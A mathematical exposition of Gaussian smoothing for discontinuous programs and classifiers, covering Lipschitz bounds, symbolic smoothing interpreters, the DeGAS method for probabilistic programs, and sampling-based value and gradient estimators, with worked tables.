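# Smoothing discontinuous programs and smoothing classifiers: what Gaussian averaging gains, what it loses, and whether the result is continuous

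## What averaging over Gaussian noise does to a jump

Gaussian smoothing turns a function with jumps into one with slopes. It adds random noise from a bell curve to the input and averages the function's output over all possible draws of the noise. Engineers have long used it to clean up signals and blur images, and computer scientists have since applied it to programs and classifiers. A program's output can change abruptly when an input crosses the threshold in an "if" statement, and smoothing makes the program easier to tune by numerical search. A classifier, often a neural network, gives every input one label from a fixed list, so it has to switch abruptly from one label to another somewhere. Smoothing a classifier makes it possible to prove that small changes to an input won't change its label.

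A function is continuous if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. The Lipschitz condition, which Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down in 1864 in a study of Fourier series, is stricter. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a function as L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. The square root is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without bound as the input approaches zero. A function with a jump has none either, because two inputs on opposite sides of the jump can be as close together as we like while their outputs stay at least a fixed distance apart.

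Where a function is differentiable, its gradient is the list of its slopes along each input coordinate, and the gradient's length is the slope in the steepest direction. If the function is differentiable everywhere, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that the gradient's length never exceeds.

### The smoothed function

Let f be the original function, the program or classifier before smoothing. Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable, a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose density is the bell curve φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). Pick a positive number σ, the noise scale. The smoothed function F then has the value

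F(x) = E[f(x + σZ)],

where E stands for the average over all draws of Z. About two thirds of the draws move the input by less than σ and about 95 per cent by less than 2σ, so F(x) mostly reflects what f does within a couple of σ of x. If f has several inputs, each one receives its own independent draw at the same σ. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2010), in *Smooth Interpretation*, brought this definition to programs. They write β for σ, and they call the ordinary meaning of a program its "crisp semantics" to set it apart from the smoothed one.

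The same average, as an integral, reads

F(x) = ∫ f(t) · (1/σ) φ((t − x)/σ) dt.

This is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, also called the Weierstrass transform of f. F(x) is a weighted average of the values of f, with weights given by a bell curve centred at x.

The integral also shows why smoothing works. In E[f(x + σZ)], x sits inside f, so a small change in x can carry f over a jump. In the integral, x appears only inside the bell curve, so changing x moves the curve and leaves the heights f(t) where they are. Since the bell curve is smooth, so is F. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2011), in *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly*, state that the smoothed function has derivatives of every order at every point, however discontinuous the program was.

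### One branch in full

The smallest program with a jump has a single branch: if x is above a, return 1, otherwise return 0. An average of zeros and ones is just the share of ones, so F(x) is the probability that x + σZ lands above a. That happens when Z exceeds (a − x)/σ. The bell curve is symmetric, so this has the same probability as Z falling below (x − a)/σ. Write Φ(c) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below c. Then

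F(x) = Φ((x − a)/σ),

an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at the threshold. Both program papers work this example and print the answer as (1 + erf((x − a)/(√2σ)))/2. The Gauss error function erf is a rescaled Φ, and the two expressions are equal. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama plot the curve for a = 2 with σ = 0.5 and σ = 3, and the formula gives these values:

| x | Original output | Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | Smoothed, σ = 3 |
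|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | below 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | below 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.84 |

The slope of F at x is φ((x − a)/σ)/σ. It is greatest at the threshold, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.5 and 0.13 for σ = 3. Farther from the threshold, the order reverses. At x = −1, three units to the left of the jump, the slope is about 0.08 for σ = 3 and about one hundred-millionth for σ = 0.5. The smoothed branch is never exactly flat, but at that distance the slope under the narrower noise is too small for a computer to use in searching for a way uphill.

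Wide noise makes F less accurate. At x = 1 in the table, the program returns 0, while its smoothed form with σ = 3 returns 0.37. Shrinking σ brings F closer to the program at every x except a, where F stays at one half. But just to the right of a, the program returns 1 while F is barely above one half, whatever the value of σ. Smaller noise therefore narrows the band in which the two functions disagree but leaves the worst disagreement at one half. Other ways of averaging would not reduce it, because no continuous function can stay closer than one half to both sides of a jump of height one.

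Smoothing can also nearly erase a feature. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's next example returns 1 when x lies between a and c and 0 otherwise, and its smoothed form is Φ((c − x)/σ) − Φ((a − x)/σ). With their values a = −5, c = 5 and σ = 2, the smoothed bump is 0.99 high at its centre. If the interval is only 0.1 wide and σ is 3, the bump never rises above 0.014. If that narrow interval held the only good settings of a program, they would be barely visible in the smoothed function.

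### A speed limit for every function with outputs between 0 and 1

The figure 1/(σ√(2π)) also applies beyond a single branch. It is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed form of any function f whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, however many inputs and jumps f has.

The proof starts from the integral. Since x appears only inside the bell curve, differentiating F means differentiating the bell curve and leaving f alone. For any direction u of length 1, the slope of F in that direction comes out as

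(1/σ) E[f(x + σZ) · (Z·u)],

where Z·u is the component of the noise along u. The formula involves outputs of f, each weighted by the noise that produced it, and no derivative of f anywhere. Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization*, rely on exactly this when they tune controllers for simulated robots, where the reward comes out of a simulator that supplies no gradients.

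Now Z·u is itself a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0, so adding a constant to f or subtracting one leaves the slope unchanged. Subtract one half:

(1/σ) E[(f(x + σZ) − ½) · (Z·u)].

Because f takes values between 0 and 1, it differs from ½ by at most ½, so the slope is at most (1/(2σ)) E|Z·u|. Z·u is a standard Gaussian variable, whose mean absolute value is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the slope is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), about 0.40/σ. A function whose slope never exceeds L in any direction is L-Lipschitz, which follows from integrating the slope along the straight line between two inputs.

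If the outputs of f span a range of width W instead of 1, the same steps bound the slope by W/(σ√(2π)). A program that returns either 0 or 10 therefore has a smoothed form with slope at most about 4/σ. If the outputs are unbounded, the argument gives no bound, and the slope of the smoothed form can grow without limit. For example, smoothing f(x) = x² gives x² + σ², which has the same slope as f, 2x.

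The first lemma of *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the constant √(2/π) for outputs between 0 and 1 and σ = 1, which is twice 1/(σ√(2π)). The lemma is correct but loose, because its proof uses only |f| ≤ 1 and so allows for outputs from −1 to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from f first would remove the extra factor of two. The constant 1/(σ√(2π)) cannot be improved, since the single branch, once averaged, has exactly that slope at its threshold.

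Their second lemma is sharper, and it explains why the single branch keeps turning up. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ, so that a standard Gaussian variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The lemma shows that Φ⁻¹(F(x)), the smoothed output after this transformation, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when σ = 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the general figure, 1/σ. It follows that wherever F has the value p, its slope is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. A smoothed function must therefore change slowly where its value is close to 0 or 1. The limit is the familiar 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, but drops to 0.18/σ at p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ at p = 0.99.

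To prove it, we fix the average output p and find the f that makes the slope in direction u as large as possible. The slope formula weights each output by Z·u, so f should return 1 where Z·u is largest, over a region just big enough to give the average p, and 0 everywhere else. This f has one flat boundary perpendicular to u, so it is the one-branch program in more dimensions. On the stretched scale, its smoothed form is (x − a)/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ. No other arrangement of jumps gives a steeper smoothed function at the same value of p.

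### Where the idea and its name came from

Gaussian smoothing was a standard filter for noisy signals and images well before anyone applied it to software, which seemed a poor candidate. In 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the United States on the computing for its planned missile defence, and explained why in a set of short essays. In one of these, from *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) traced part of the unreliability of software to mathematics. Continuous functions describe a traditional analog machine, so small changes in its input cause correspondingly small changes in its output, and it can contain "no hidden surprises". The functions that describe software are not continuous, so the engineer's usual mathematics doesn't help to check them. Parnas named logic as a possible replacement because it can deal with discontinuous functions, but he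 judged it far from able to handle even small software systems.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama open their 2010 paper with Parnas's remark. They don't dispute that programs may be discontinuous, but answer that smooth approximations of them can still be useful. They found one earlier attempt, a brief 1991 note by Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama say the note identified no application and that its only technical result was a simple proof that a smooth function can capture any discrete transition system (a machine that steps between separate states). They also point to neural networks, whose designers had long replaced hard thresholds with S-shaped curves to make learning more efficient. Smoothing a program similarly softens each branch, but the noise on the program's input determines the softening, so nobody has to pick a separate curve for every "if".

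The term "randomized smoothing" was used in optimization before it was applied to classifiers. In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2012) define the same average, for Gaussian and other noise, and credit several earlier authors with noticing that random perturbation of the input makes a function smooth. Their functions are convex (bowl-shaped) and may have kinks, as |x| has at zero. A kink is a milder defect than a jump because the function is already continuous, and smoothing adds only a gradient that exists everywhere and changes gradually. If a convex function of d inputs has Lipschitz constant L, its smoothed form lies above it by at most Lσ√d at every point, so the error can be made small everywhere at once by shrinking σ. This guarantee fails for a jump, where a gap of one half remains however small σ is.

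The method first appeared for classifiers under the name "PixelDP". "DP" stands for differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what a computation can reveal about any one person's data, and the first proofs used its inequalities. Cohen and colleagues switched to the name "randomized smoothing" because their tighter analysis no longer involved privacy.

### Two uses

Suppose a program starts with z = 0 and subtracts 2 if both x₁ and x₂ are positive, and we want the inputs that minimize z. Outside the positive quadrant z is 0 everywhere, so a local search, which compares nearby values, has no direction to follow. Optimizers call such a flat region far from the minimum a plateau. The smoothed program is −2Φ(x₁/σ)Φ(x₂/σ). At (−1, −1) with σ = 1, its value is −0.05 and decreases as either input increases, so a local search can move towards the quadrant. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama use such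 slopes to tune the numerical settings of control programs for a thermostat, a gearbox and a wheel with a brake. They approximate the average by applying symbolic rules to the source code.

Labels such as "cat" and "dog" can't be averaged, so each class gets its own function, which equals 1 where the classifier outputs that class and 0 everywhere else. The smoothed function is the probability that the classifier outputs the class when Gaussian noise is added to the input. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the limit on how fast a smoothed function can change applies to it, whatever network the classifier uses. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues returns the class with the highest probability. Because the limit applies to every class's probability, a class that leads by a clear margin at one input also has the highest probability at every input within a certified radius.

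## Computing a smoothed program from its source code

Smoothing a single branch was easy because computing the average required only one probability. In a longer program, the noise can lead to many paths through the branches and loops, and the average has to include all of them. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2011) call exact smoothing of arbitrary programs undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every program. They don't prove this, but there is a short proof.

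No algorithm can compute the smoothed value of every program from its source code, even if the programs all finish on every input. Given a computation M, we can write a program that rounds |x| down to a whole number n and runs M for n steps. If M halts at exactly step n, the program returns a number that is at least 1 divided by the probability that |σZ| rounds down to n. Otherwise it returns 0. This program finishes on every input, and its smoothed value at x = 0 is at least 1 if M halts and 0 if it never does. Computing this value, even to within 0.4, would let us determine whether M halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every M.

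A method for all programs therefore has to be approximate. The simplest is to run the program on many noisy copies of the input and average the outputs. In 2010 Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected this because they knew of no way to sample inputs that was sure to cover the runs with the most influence on the average. The program built from M is an extreme case, since one narrow range of inputs, possibly very far out, can account for the whole average. Their interpreter runs the program once, on a probability distribution instead of a single input, and returns the mean of the output distribution.

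### The rules of the 2010 interpreter

The interpreter stores the program's state as a Gaussian mixture, which is a list of components, each with a weight and, for every program variable, a mean and a standard deviation. Within a component, the variables are independent. The list starts with one component of weight 1, whose means are the input values and whose standard deviations are all σ.

At a test such as x > a, the interpreter computes each component's probability p that x exceeds a. If the component has mean m and standard deviation s for x, then p = Φ((m − a)/s). The interpreter sends one copy of the component into the true branch with its weight multiplied by p, and another into the false branch with its weight multiplied by 1 − p. Both copies keep the old means and standard deviations. The interpreter never rescales the weights afterwards, so the total weight at any point in the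 program estimates the probability that a run gets there. For a test of the form "A and B", the interpreter multiplies the two probabilities. This is correct if A and B concern independent variables, but "x > 0 and x > 0" gets p² instead of p because both conditions concern the same variable.

An assignment changes only the mean of the assigned variable. For y := 3x + 1, the interpreter evaluates 3x + 1 at the component's mean for x, stores the result as the mean for y, and leaves the standard deviation of y unchanged. In an exact calculation, the standard deviation of y would be three times that of x, and y would be perfectly correlated with x, but the interpreter treats them as independent. For x := x·x, where x has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interpreter stores μ² as the new mean, but the exact mean is μ² + σ². Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama say the rule is the best possible if standard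 deviations stay fixed, and that they chose it to keep the interpreter simple.

Where two branches join, the interpreter concatenates their lists. This step loses nothing, but it means that every branch can double the number of components, and thirty branches in a row can produce about a billion. The interpreter therefore has a limit N. When a list is longer than N, a procedure named Restrict merges the pair of components that is cheapest to merge, and repeats this until N are left. The merged component has the sum of the two weights and the weighted average of the two means. The cost of a merge is the distance each mean has to move, multiplied by its weight and added up. For components with weights v and w whose means are a distance d apart, that comes to 2vwd/(v + w), so Restrict prefers components that are light or close together. The merged standard deviation grows with d. (The formula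 in the paper adds a squared distance to a standard deviation, which mixes units. The usual rule adds it to the variance, the square of the standard deviation.)

Merging makes large programs tractable. The paper's 200-step gearbox simulation has on the order of 2²⁰⁰ routes, and the interpreter handled it with 80 components. But a merged component can describe a state that no run of the program reaches. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, give the example of a variable z that is 1 on one route and 0 on another, each with weight one half. After a merge, z has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the rest of the program uses those values. Merging also brings small jumps back into the output, because a tiny change in the input can change which pair of components the interpreter merges.

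The interpreter treats a loop as a repeated branch. On each pass, the part of the distribution that fails the loop's test leaves, and the rest goes through the loop body. The interpreter stops unrolling once the weight still in the loop is below 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 passes if half the weight leaves on each pass. The cut-off depends only on the weight, so the interpreter can miss a rare long run whose output is large enough to matter to the average.

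### One program by hand

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama trace their interpreter on the program "if x is above 0 then keep x, else x := 0", which returns the larger of x and 0. With x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the initial component has weight 1, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the test succeeds with probability Φ(0.5), about 0.69. In the true branch, the component has weight 0.69 and mean 0.5. In the false branch, it has weight 0.31, and the assignment moves its mean to 0. Its standard deviation stays at 1, although x is now exactly 0. After the join, the list has both components, and the interpreter returns 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.345.

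We can compute the exact average for comparison. Only noisy inputs above 0 contribute, and each contributes its own value x + σz, so

F(x) = ∫ (x + σz) φ(z) dz, taken over z > −x/σ.

The x part gives x times the probability that Z exceeds −x/σ, which is xΦ(x/σ). For the σz part, note that the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral of zφ(z) from −x/σ upwards is φ(−x/σ), which equals φ(x/σ). Together,

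F(x) = xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ).

At x = 0.5 and σ = 1 this is 0.346 + 0.352 = 0.698, about twice the interpreter's answer. The 2010 paper gives the second term as σe^(−x²/2σ²)/2, apparently a slip for σe^(−x²/2σ²)/√(2π). At x = 0 the average must be half the mean of |σZ|, which is 0.40σ. The formula above gives this value, but a denominator of 2 would give 0.50σ.

The interpreter outputs xΦ(x/σ) for this program, so the whole error is the missing term σφ(x/σ). The error comes from the branch rule, which leaves the mean at 0.5 after the test x > 0. The test removes the low noisy inputs, so the mean of those that pass is higher. Here it is 1.01, and 0.69 × 1.01 gives the exact answer up to rounding.

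| x | Program | Exact average, σ = 1 | Interpreter, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.159 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.198 | −0.154 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 1.954 |

(The paper's 0.345 comes from rounding Φ(0.5) before multiplying.) For negative x the interpreter returns negative numbers, although the program's outputs, and therefore their average, are never negative. The exact average increases with x, but the interpreter's version has a minimum at about x = −0.75σ, where it equals −0.17σ, and a search for the minimum would settle there. This would do no harm here, because every negative x minimizes the program's output. If the output fed into a larger calculation, the false minimum could mislead the search. The error is at most 0.40σ here, so it shrinks along with the noise.

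Because the interpreter discards the outcome of a test, it can also give weight to routes that no run can take. Suppose the program tests x > 0 twice in a row without changing x. The component that passed the first test still has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the interpreter treats 31 per cent of it as failing the second. The route that passes the first test and fails the second therefore gets a weight of 0.21.

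### Which approximation costs most

Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger list four assumptions behind the interpreter: the inputs to each operation are independent, every result is Gaussian, branches don't truncate distributions, and a fixed number of components is enough. They wanted to use the interpreter to compute gradients. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule to each arithmetic step of a program as it runs. On a branching program, it gives the slope along the path that run took and leaves out the possibility of switching paths. The interpreter's arithmetic includes the probability of switching, because that probability determines the weights.

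Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger illustrate this with a program that sets y = 3x + 1 and then returns 1 if y is below 0 and 0 otherwise. Ordinary automatic differentiation gives a slope of 0 on either branch. The smoothed output is Φ(−(3x + 1)/(3σ)), whose slope at x = 0 with σ = 1 is −0.38. The interpreter gets this right only if it uses the correct standard deviation for y, 3σ, which it computes from the derivatives it already tracks. The 2010 assignment rule would leave the standard deviation at σ and, with the same x and σ, give an output of 0.16 instead of 0.37.

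They also tried correcting the means after each branch. In preliminary experiments on a small synthetic program, they compared the interpreter's derivative with an unbiased estimate of the exact one. Better standard deviations brought the two closer together. But when they cut the number of tracked routes to a small fraction of the total, as larger programs require, the derivative fluctuated and sometimes had the wrong sign. The limit on tracked routes outweighed the gains from the other corrections, so the missing truncation, which causes all the error in a one-branch program, is a lesser problem in a program with thousands of routes. They therefore stopped refining those corrections and worked on the merging rule instead. One of their alternatives ignores the weights when it picks a pair, another merges the two lightest routes, and a third discards the lightest. All three are worse approximations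 in theory, but they can speed up optimization because they take less computation or give steadier gradients.

### Bracketing the program between two simpler ones

The 2010 interpreter gives no bound on its error. In 2011 Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama described a different design, which returns an interval guaranteed to contain the exact average. It works on programs whose assignments are linear. Each path through such a program can be written as an expression "if B then F else 0". The guard B combines all the tests along the path, rewritten as conditions on the original input, and F is the linear function that the path's assignments compute together. Every input satisfies exactly one guard, so the program is the sum of these expressions, and its smoothed form is the sum of their smoothed forms.

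If the guard is an interval, a < t < b, and F(t) = αt + γ, the smoothed expression has a closed form:

(αx + γ)[Φ((b − x)/σ) − Φ((a − x)/σ)] + ασ[φ((a − x)/σ) − φ((b − x)/σ)].

With a = 0, b = ∞, α = 1 and γ = 0, this reduces to the formula derived above, so the new design gives 0.698 for the example that the old one gets wrong. With several variables, the same calculation works when the guard is a box (an interval for each variable), because the noise on each variable is independent, so we can integrate over one variable at a time.

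An analysis of the source code can handle guards that don't describe boxes, such as x₁ + x₂ > 0, and loops with infinitely many routes. It encloses the guards of a group of expressions in one box and finds two linear functions, one above every expression in the group and one below. Where an expression's own guard fails inside the box, that expression is 0, so the bounds must allow for 0 there as well. The analysis merges boxes to keep their number within a limit. For loops it uses widening, a standard technique that loosens the bounds until another pass through the loop no longer changes them. The upper functions add up to a program P_sup and the lower ones to a program P_inf, with P_inf ≤ P ≤ P_sup at every input. Both have closed-form smoothed versions, whose values at x are the ends of the interval.

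Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama require three properties of such an interpreter. Soundness means that the exact smoothed value lies inside the interval for every x and σ. Robustness means that the interval's endpoints are infinitely differentiable in the inputs, with first derivatives bounded by a linear function of x and σ. β-robustness, named after their symbol for σ, requires a similar linear bound on the derivative with respect to σ. They want this bound because their search lowers σ in stages, and if the function changed too abruptly between stages, the minimum found at one stage would be useless at the next.

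The proof of soundness uses the fact that Gaussian averaging preserves order. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so if one function is at least as large as another at every input, its Gaussian average is at least as large too. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama call convolution with a Gaussian a monotone map for this reason. Since P_inf ≤ P ≤ P_sup, the smoothed program lies between the smoothed versions of P_inf and P_sup.

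Soundness doesn't limit the width of the interval. Suppose a program returns 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. The guard holds on a half-plane, and the only box that contains this half-plane is the whole plane. The tightest linear functions that lie above and below the program on the whole plane are the constants 1 and 0, so the interval is [0, 1] for every input. This is correct but doesn't help a search. The exact average is Φ((x₁ + x₂)/(σ√2)), which is easy to compute by other means. The product rule doesn't help the 2010 interpreter here either, but the interpreter could assign x₁ + x₂ to a new variable and would at least return something that rises in the right direction.

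Both robustness theorems hold for σ above any fixed positive constant. The lower limit is needed to bound the factors of 1/σ² and 1/σ³ that come from differentiating the Gaussian with respect to an input and to σ, respectively. Some such condition is unavoidable, since even the single branch gets arbitrarily steep as σ shrinks.

The bound on the slope grows with x, so it is weaker than the constant bound for functions with outputs between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a program keeps x₂ if x₁ > 0 and sets it to 0 otherwise. Its guards are boxes, so the interpreter returns the exact smoothed value, x₂Φ(x₁/σ). At x₁ = 0, the slope in the x₁ direction is 0.40x₂/σ, which is proportional to the height of the jump. The rate at which the slope changes also grows with x₂ without limit, so the gradient is not Lipschitz-continuous. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama state that robustness guarantees this condition,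 under which many optimization methods work best, but it does not hold for this program.

The 2011 paper reports no experiments, so it remains unclear how wide the intervals become on realistic programs. The tool that Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama released does not settle this, because it implements the 2010 algorithm, as they explain in *Euler*.

### Programs that draw their own random numbers

Recent work applies Gaussian mixtures to probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers as they run. A statistician might write one to model how some data arose, then look for the parameters that make the observed data most likely. Because the program is already random, its branch probabilities can be smooth without adding noise to an input. For example, if v is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 5, the test v > 0 succeeds with probability Φ(μ/5), which changes smoothly with μ.

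*DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to optimize such parameters without drawing any samples. It handles programs without loops and builds on SOGA, an interpreter from *Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023). SOGA also stores the state as a Gaussian mixture, but each component records how the variables vary together, so after y := 3x + 1, y has the right standard deviation and the right correlation with x. At a branch, SOGA replaces the truncated distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariances.

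This corrects the faulty branch rule above. If x is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the component in the true branch gets mean 1.01 and standard deviation 0.70, and the program's average output is 0.698. The shape of the distribution is still only approximate. The new Gaussian has about 7 per cent of its weight below 0, where no run in the true branch can be, compared with 31 per cent under the 2010 rule. Errors can therefore still build up over a series of branches, but more slowly.

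SOGA alone isn't enough for gradient-based search, because some variables have no spread. After y := 2, or after a coin flip that sets y to 0 or 1, the density of y consists of infinitely thin spikes, and the likelihood of the data has no usable derivative. DeGAS adds Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation ε to such variables, but this noise can change the results of tests. If a program sets x := 0 and then requires x ≥ 0, the requirement always holds without noise but fails half the time with it. DeGAS therefore moves the threshold by a margin δ, so that x ≥ 0 becomes x > −δ and x > 0 becomes x > δ. As ε shrinks, δ has to shrink too, but more slowly than the standard deviation of x, so that a growing share of the noise falls on the correct side. Randone and colleagues used ε = 0.001 and δ = √ε, about 0.032, which puts the threshold more than 30 standard deviations from zero.

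They prove that the resulting densities and route probabilities are differentiable in the parameters, and that the results approach SOGA's as ε goes to 0. SOGA's results are also approximate. The 2023 paper proves that Gaussian mixtures can come arbitrarily close to a program's exact distribution under mild conditions, but the theorem covers a family of approximations that can match higher-order moments. DeGAS uses the one that matches only means and covariances, and reducing ε does not remove the resulting error. In their tests, Randone and colleagues found that this was the main source of error, and that reducing ε below 0.01 hardly changed the results.

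They compared DeGAS with two standard methods on thirteen benchmark programs. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the problem by following gradients, which are usually estimated from samples, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long chain of samples. For twelve of the programs, they generated 1,000 data points with known parameters and measured the average relative error of the parameters each method recovered. DeGAS had the lowest error on eight, tied with variational inference on one, and had a higher error than MCMC on three. The table shows six of these twelve programs, with running times in brackets.

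| Benchmark | Variational inference | MCMC | DeGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MurderMistery | 8.015 (0.8 s) | 2.303 (14 s) | 0.203 (2.5 s) |
| ClinicalTrial | 1.980 (1.1 s) | 2.536 (120 s) | 0.657 (17 s) |
| AlterMu | 1.043 (1.0 s) | no result in 600 s | 0.312 (0.6 s) |
| NormalMixtures | 0.909 (1.1 s) | 0.053 (345 s) | 0.386 (2.9 s) |
| Grass | 0.306 (3.1 s) | 0.015 (58 s) | 0.036 (318 s) |
| Burglary | 0.913 (3.2 s) | 0.141 (13 s) | 1.686 (14 s) |

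On ClinicalTrial, DeGAS has the lowest error, but its parameters are still off by 66 per cent on average. For both DeGAS and variational inference, Randone and colleagues tried six step sizes and reported the one with the smallest error against the true parameters, which nobody would know in practice.

The evidence for DeGAS is stronger for programs that branch on a continuous variable. In one small test, v is Gaussian with an unknown mean, and its sign determines which of two Gaussians produces the data. DeGAS optimized the parameters, while the loss under variational inference kept oscillating and MCMC did not converge. Randone and colleagues then fitted three simulated physical systems to 100 trajectories each. For a thermostat with true switching temperatures of 17 and 20, DeGAS started from 15 and 22 and reached 16.78 and 19.97 in about a minute. It did less well on a gearbox with shift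 points at 10 and 20. Starting from 8 and 12, it reached 8.69 and 19.24, so its estimate of the lower shift point moved only about a third of the way to the true value.

They also used DeGAS to maximize the probability that a ball landing on a platform with a spring and a damper would rebound to a height of at least 7. The optimization raised the computed probability from 0.002 to 0.979, but with a damping coefficient of −3.87. A damper with a negative coefficient would add energy to the ball instead of slowing it down, so no one could build it as an ordinary damper.

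Randone and colleagues believe that no one had computed gradients of probabilistic programs without sampling before. Other work continues on estimating these gradients, and *GradInf Gradient Estimation as Probabilistic Inference* (2026) treats this as a problem of probabilistic inference. Avoiding samples can be slow in programs with many branches. DeGAS did no merging in these experiments, so each test can double both the number of components and the worst-case running time. Grass and Burglary were the hardest benchmarks for this reason, since they have many nested "if" statements. SOGA has a pruning step that would limit the number of components, but it would require choosing which routes to give up, as Restrict does.

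## Estimating a smoothed program by running it on noisy inputs

Sampling is the simpler alternative to the symbolic interpreter. It runs the original program many times on noisy inputs and averages the outputs. Each run follows a single route, so there are no routes to merge or discard, however many branches the program has. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected sampling because they feared it would miss the runs that matter, and they expected the estimates to be "hopelessly inaccurate" for most programs. Whether they were right depends largely on how large the program's outputs can get.

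### Rare runs with large outputs

Suppose a program returns 1,000,000 if x > a and 0 otherwise, and the input lies 4.75σ below a. The noise pushes the input above a with a probability of one in a million, so the smoothed value is 1. If we estimate this value by averaging 100,000 runs, the chance that every run returns 0 is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90 per cent, and the estimate is then 0. If one run returns 1,000,000, the estimate is 10. The estimate is always a multiple of 10, so it can't come close to 1.

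The output has a standard deviation of about 1,000, so an average of n runs has a standard error of 1,000/√n, and reducing this to 0.1 takes 100 million runs. The error usually can't be detected from the sample. When all the runs return 0, their spread is 0, so the usual formula estimates the error as 0. The symbolic interpreter computes the exact answer for this program in a single execution, and the objection of 2010 is correct for programs like this one.

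If a program's outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits the error from estimating its smoothed value by averaging n independent noisy runs. The probability that the average is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With n = 100,000, the error is below about 0.006 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for a thermostat with two settings and for an image made up of 150,000 numbers. A branch with a probability of one in a million can change the smoothed value by at most one millionth, so missing it does little harm.

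If the outputs span a range of width W, the error bound is W times as large. For the program that returns 1,000,000, the bound is about 6,200, which is valid but too large to be useful. If the outputs have no known limit, the inequality gives no bound. Sampling therefore works better for classifiers than for programs in general, because the share of noisy copies that get a particular label is an average of zeros and ones, while a program may return a number of any size.

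### Two ways to estimate a slope

A gradient-based search needs the slope of the smoothed function, which is harder to estimate than its value. The obvious way to estimate it is to apply automatic differentiation to each noisy run and average the derivatives. Researchers call this a pathwise, first-order or reparameterization estimate.

Averaging a program's derivatives at noisy inputs gives the slope of the smoothed program when the original program is continuous, even if it has kinks. For example, the program from the previous section that returns the larger of x and 0 has derivative 1 when the noisy input is above 0 and 0 when it is below. The derivatives therefore average to Φ(x/σ), which is the slope of the smoothed program, xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ).

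Averaging derivatives fails at a jump. The one-branch program that returns 1 if x > a and 0 otherwise has derivative 0 on both sides of a, and a noisy input lands exactly on a with probability 0. Every run therefore gives 0, and so does the average, although the smoothed function has a slope of 0.40/σ at the threshold. More runs don't help, because the estimator is biased, meaning that its expected value differs from the true slope. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use the same example in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* and point out that the sample variance is also zero, so the wrong estimate looks perfectly precise.

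The alternative is the formula derived earlier, (1/σ) E[f(x + σZ) · Z], which weights each output by the noise that produced it. At the threshold, a run contributes Z/σ if Z is positive and 0 otherwise, and these contributions average to 0.40/σ. The estimator is unbiased even though f has a jump. It is known as REINFORCE in reinforcement learning, and Suh and colleagues call it zeroth-order because it uses only the program's outputs.

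Its weakness is variance. A single contribution has a standard deviation of 0.58/σ, which is larger than the slope itself. Subtracting a constant from every output leaves the expected value alone but can change the variance a great deal, as a calculation for 100 runs at the threshold shows:

| Estimator | Expected value | Standard error, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the derivatives | 0 | 0 |
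| Outputs weighted by noise | 0.40/σ | 0.058/σ |
| The same, with ½ subtracted from each output | 0.40/σ | 0.030/σ |
| The same, with 100 added to each output | 0.40/σ | 10/σ |

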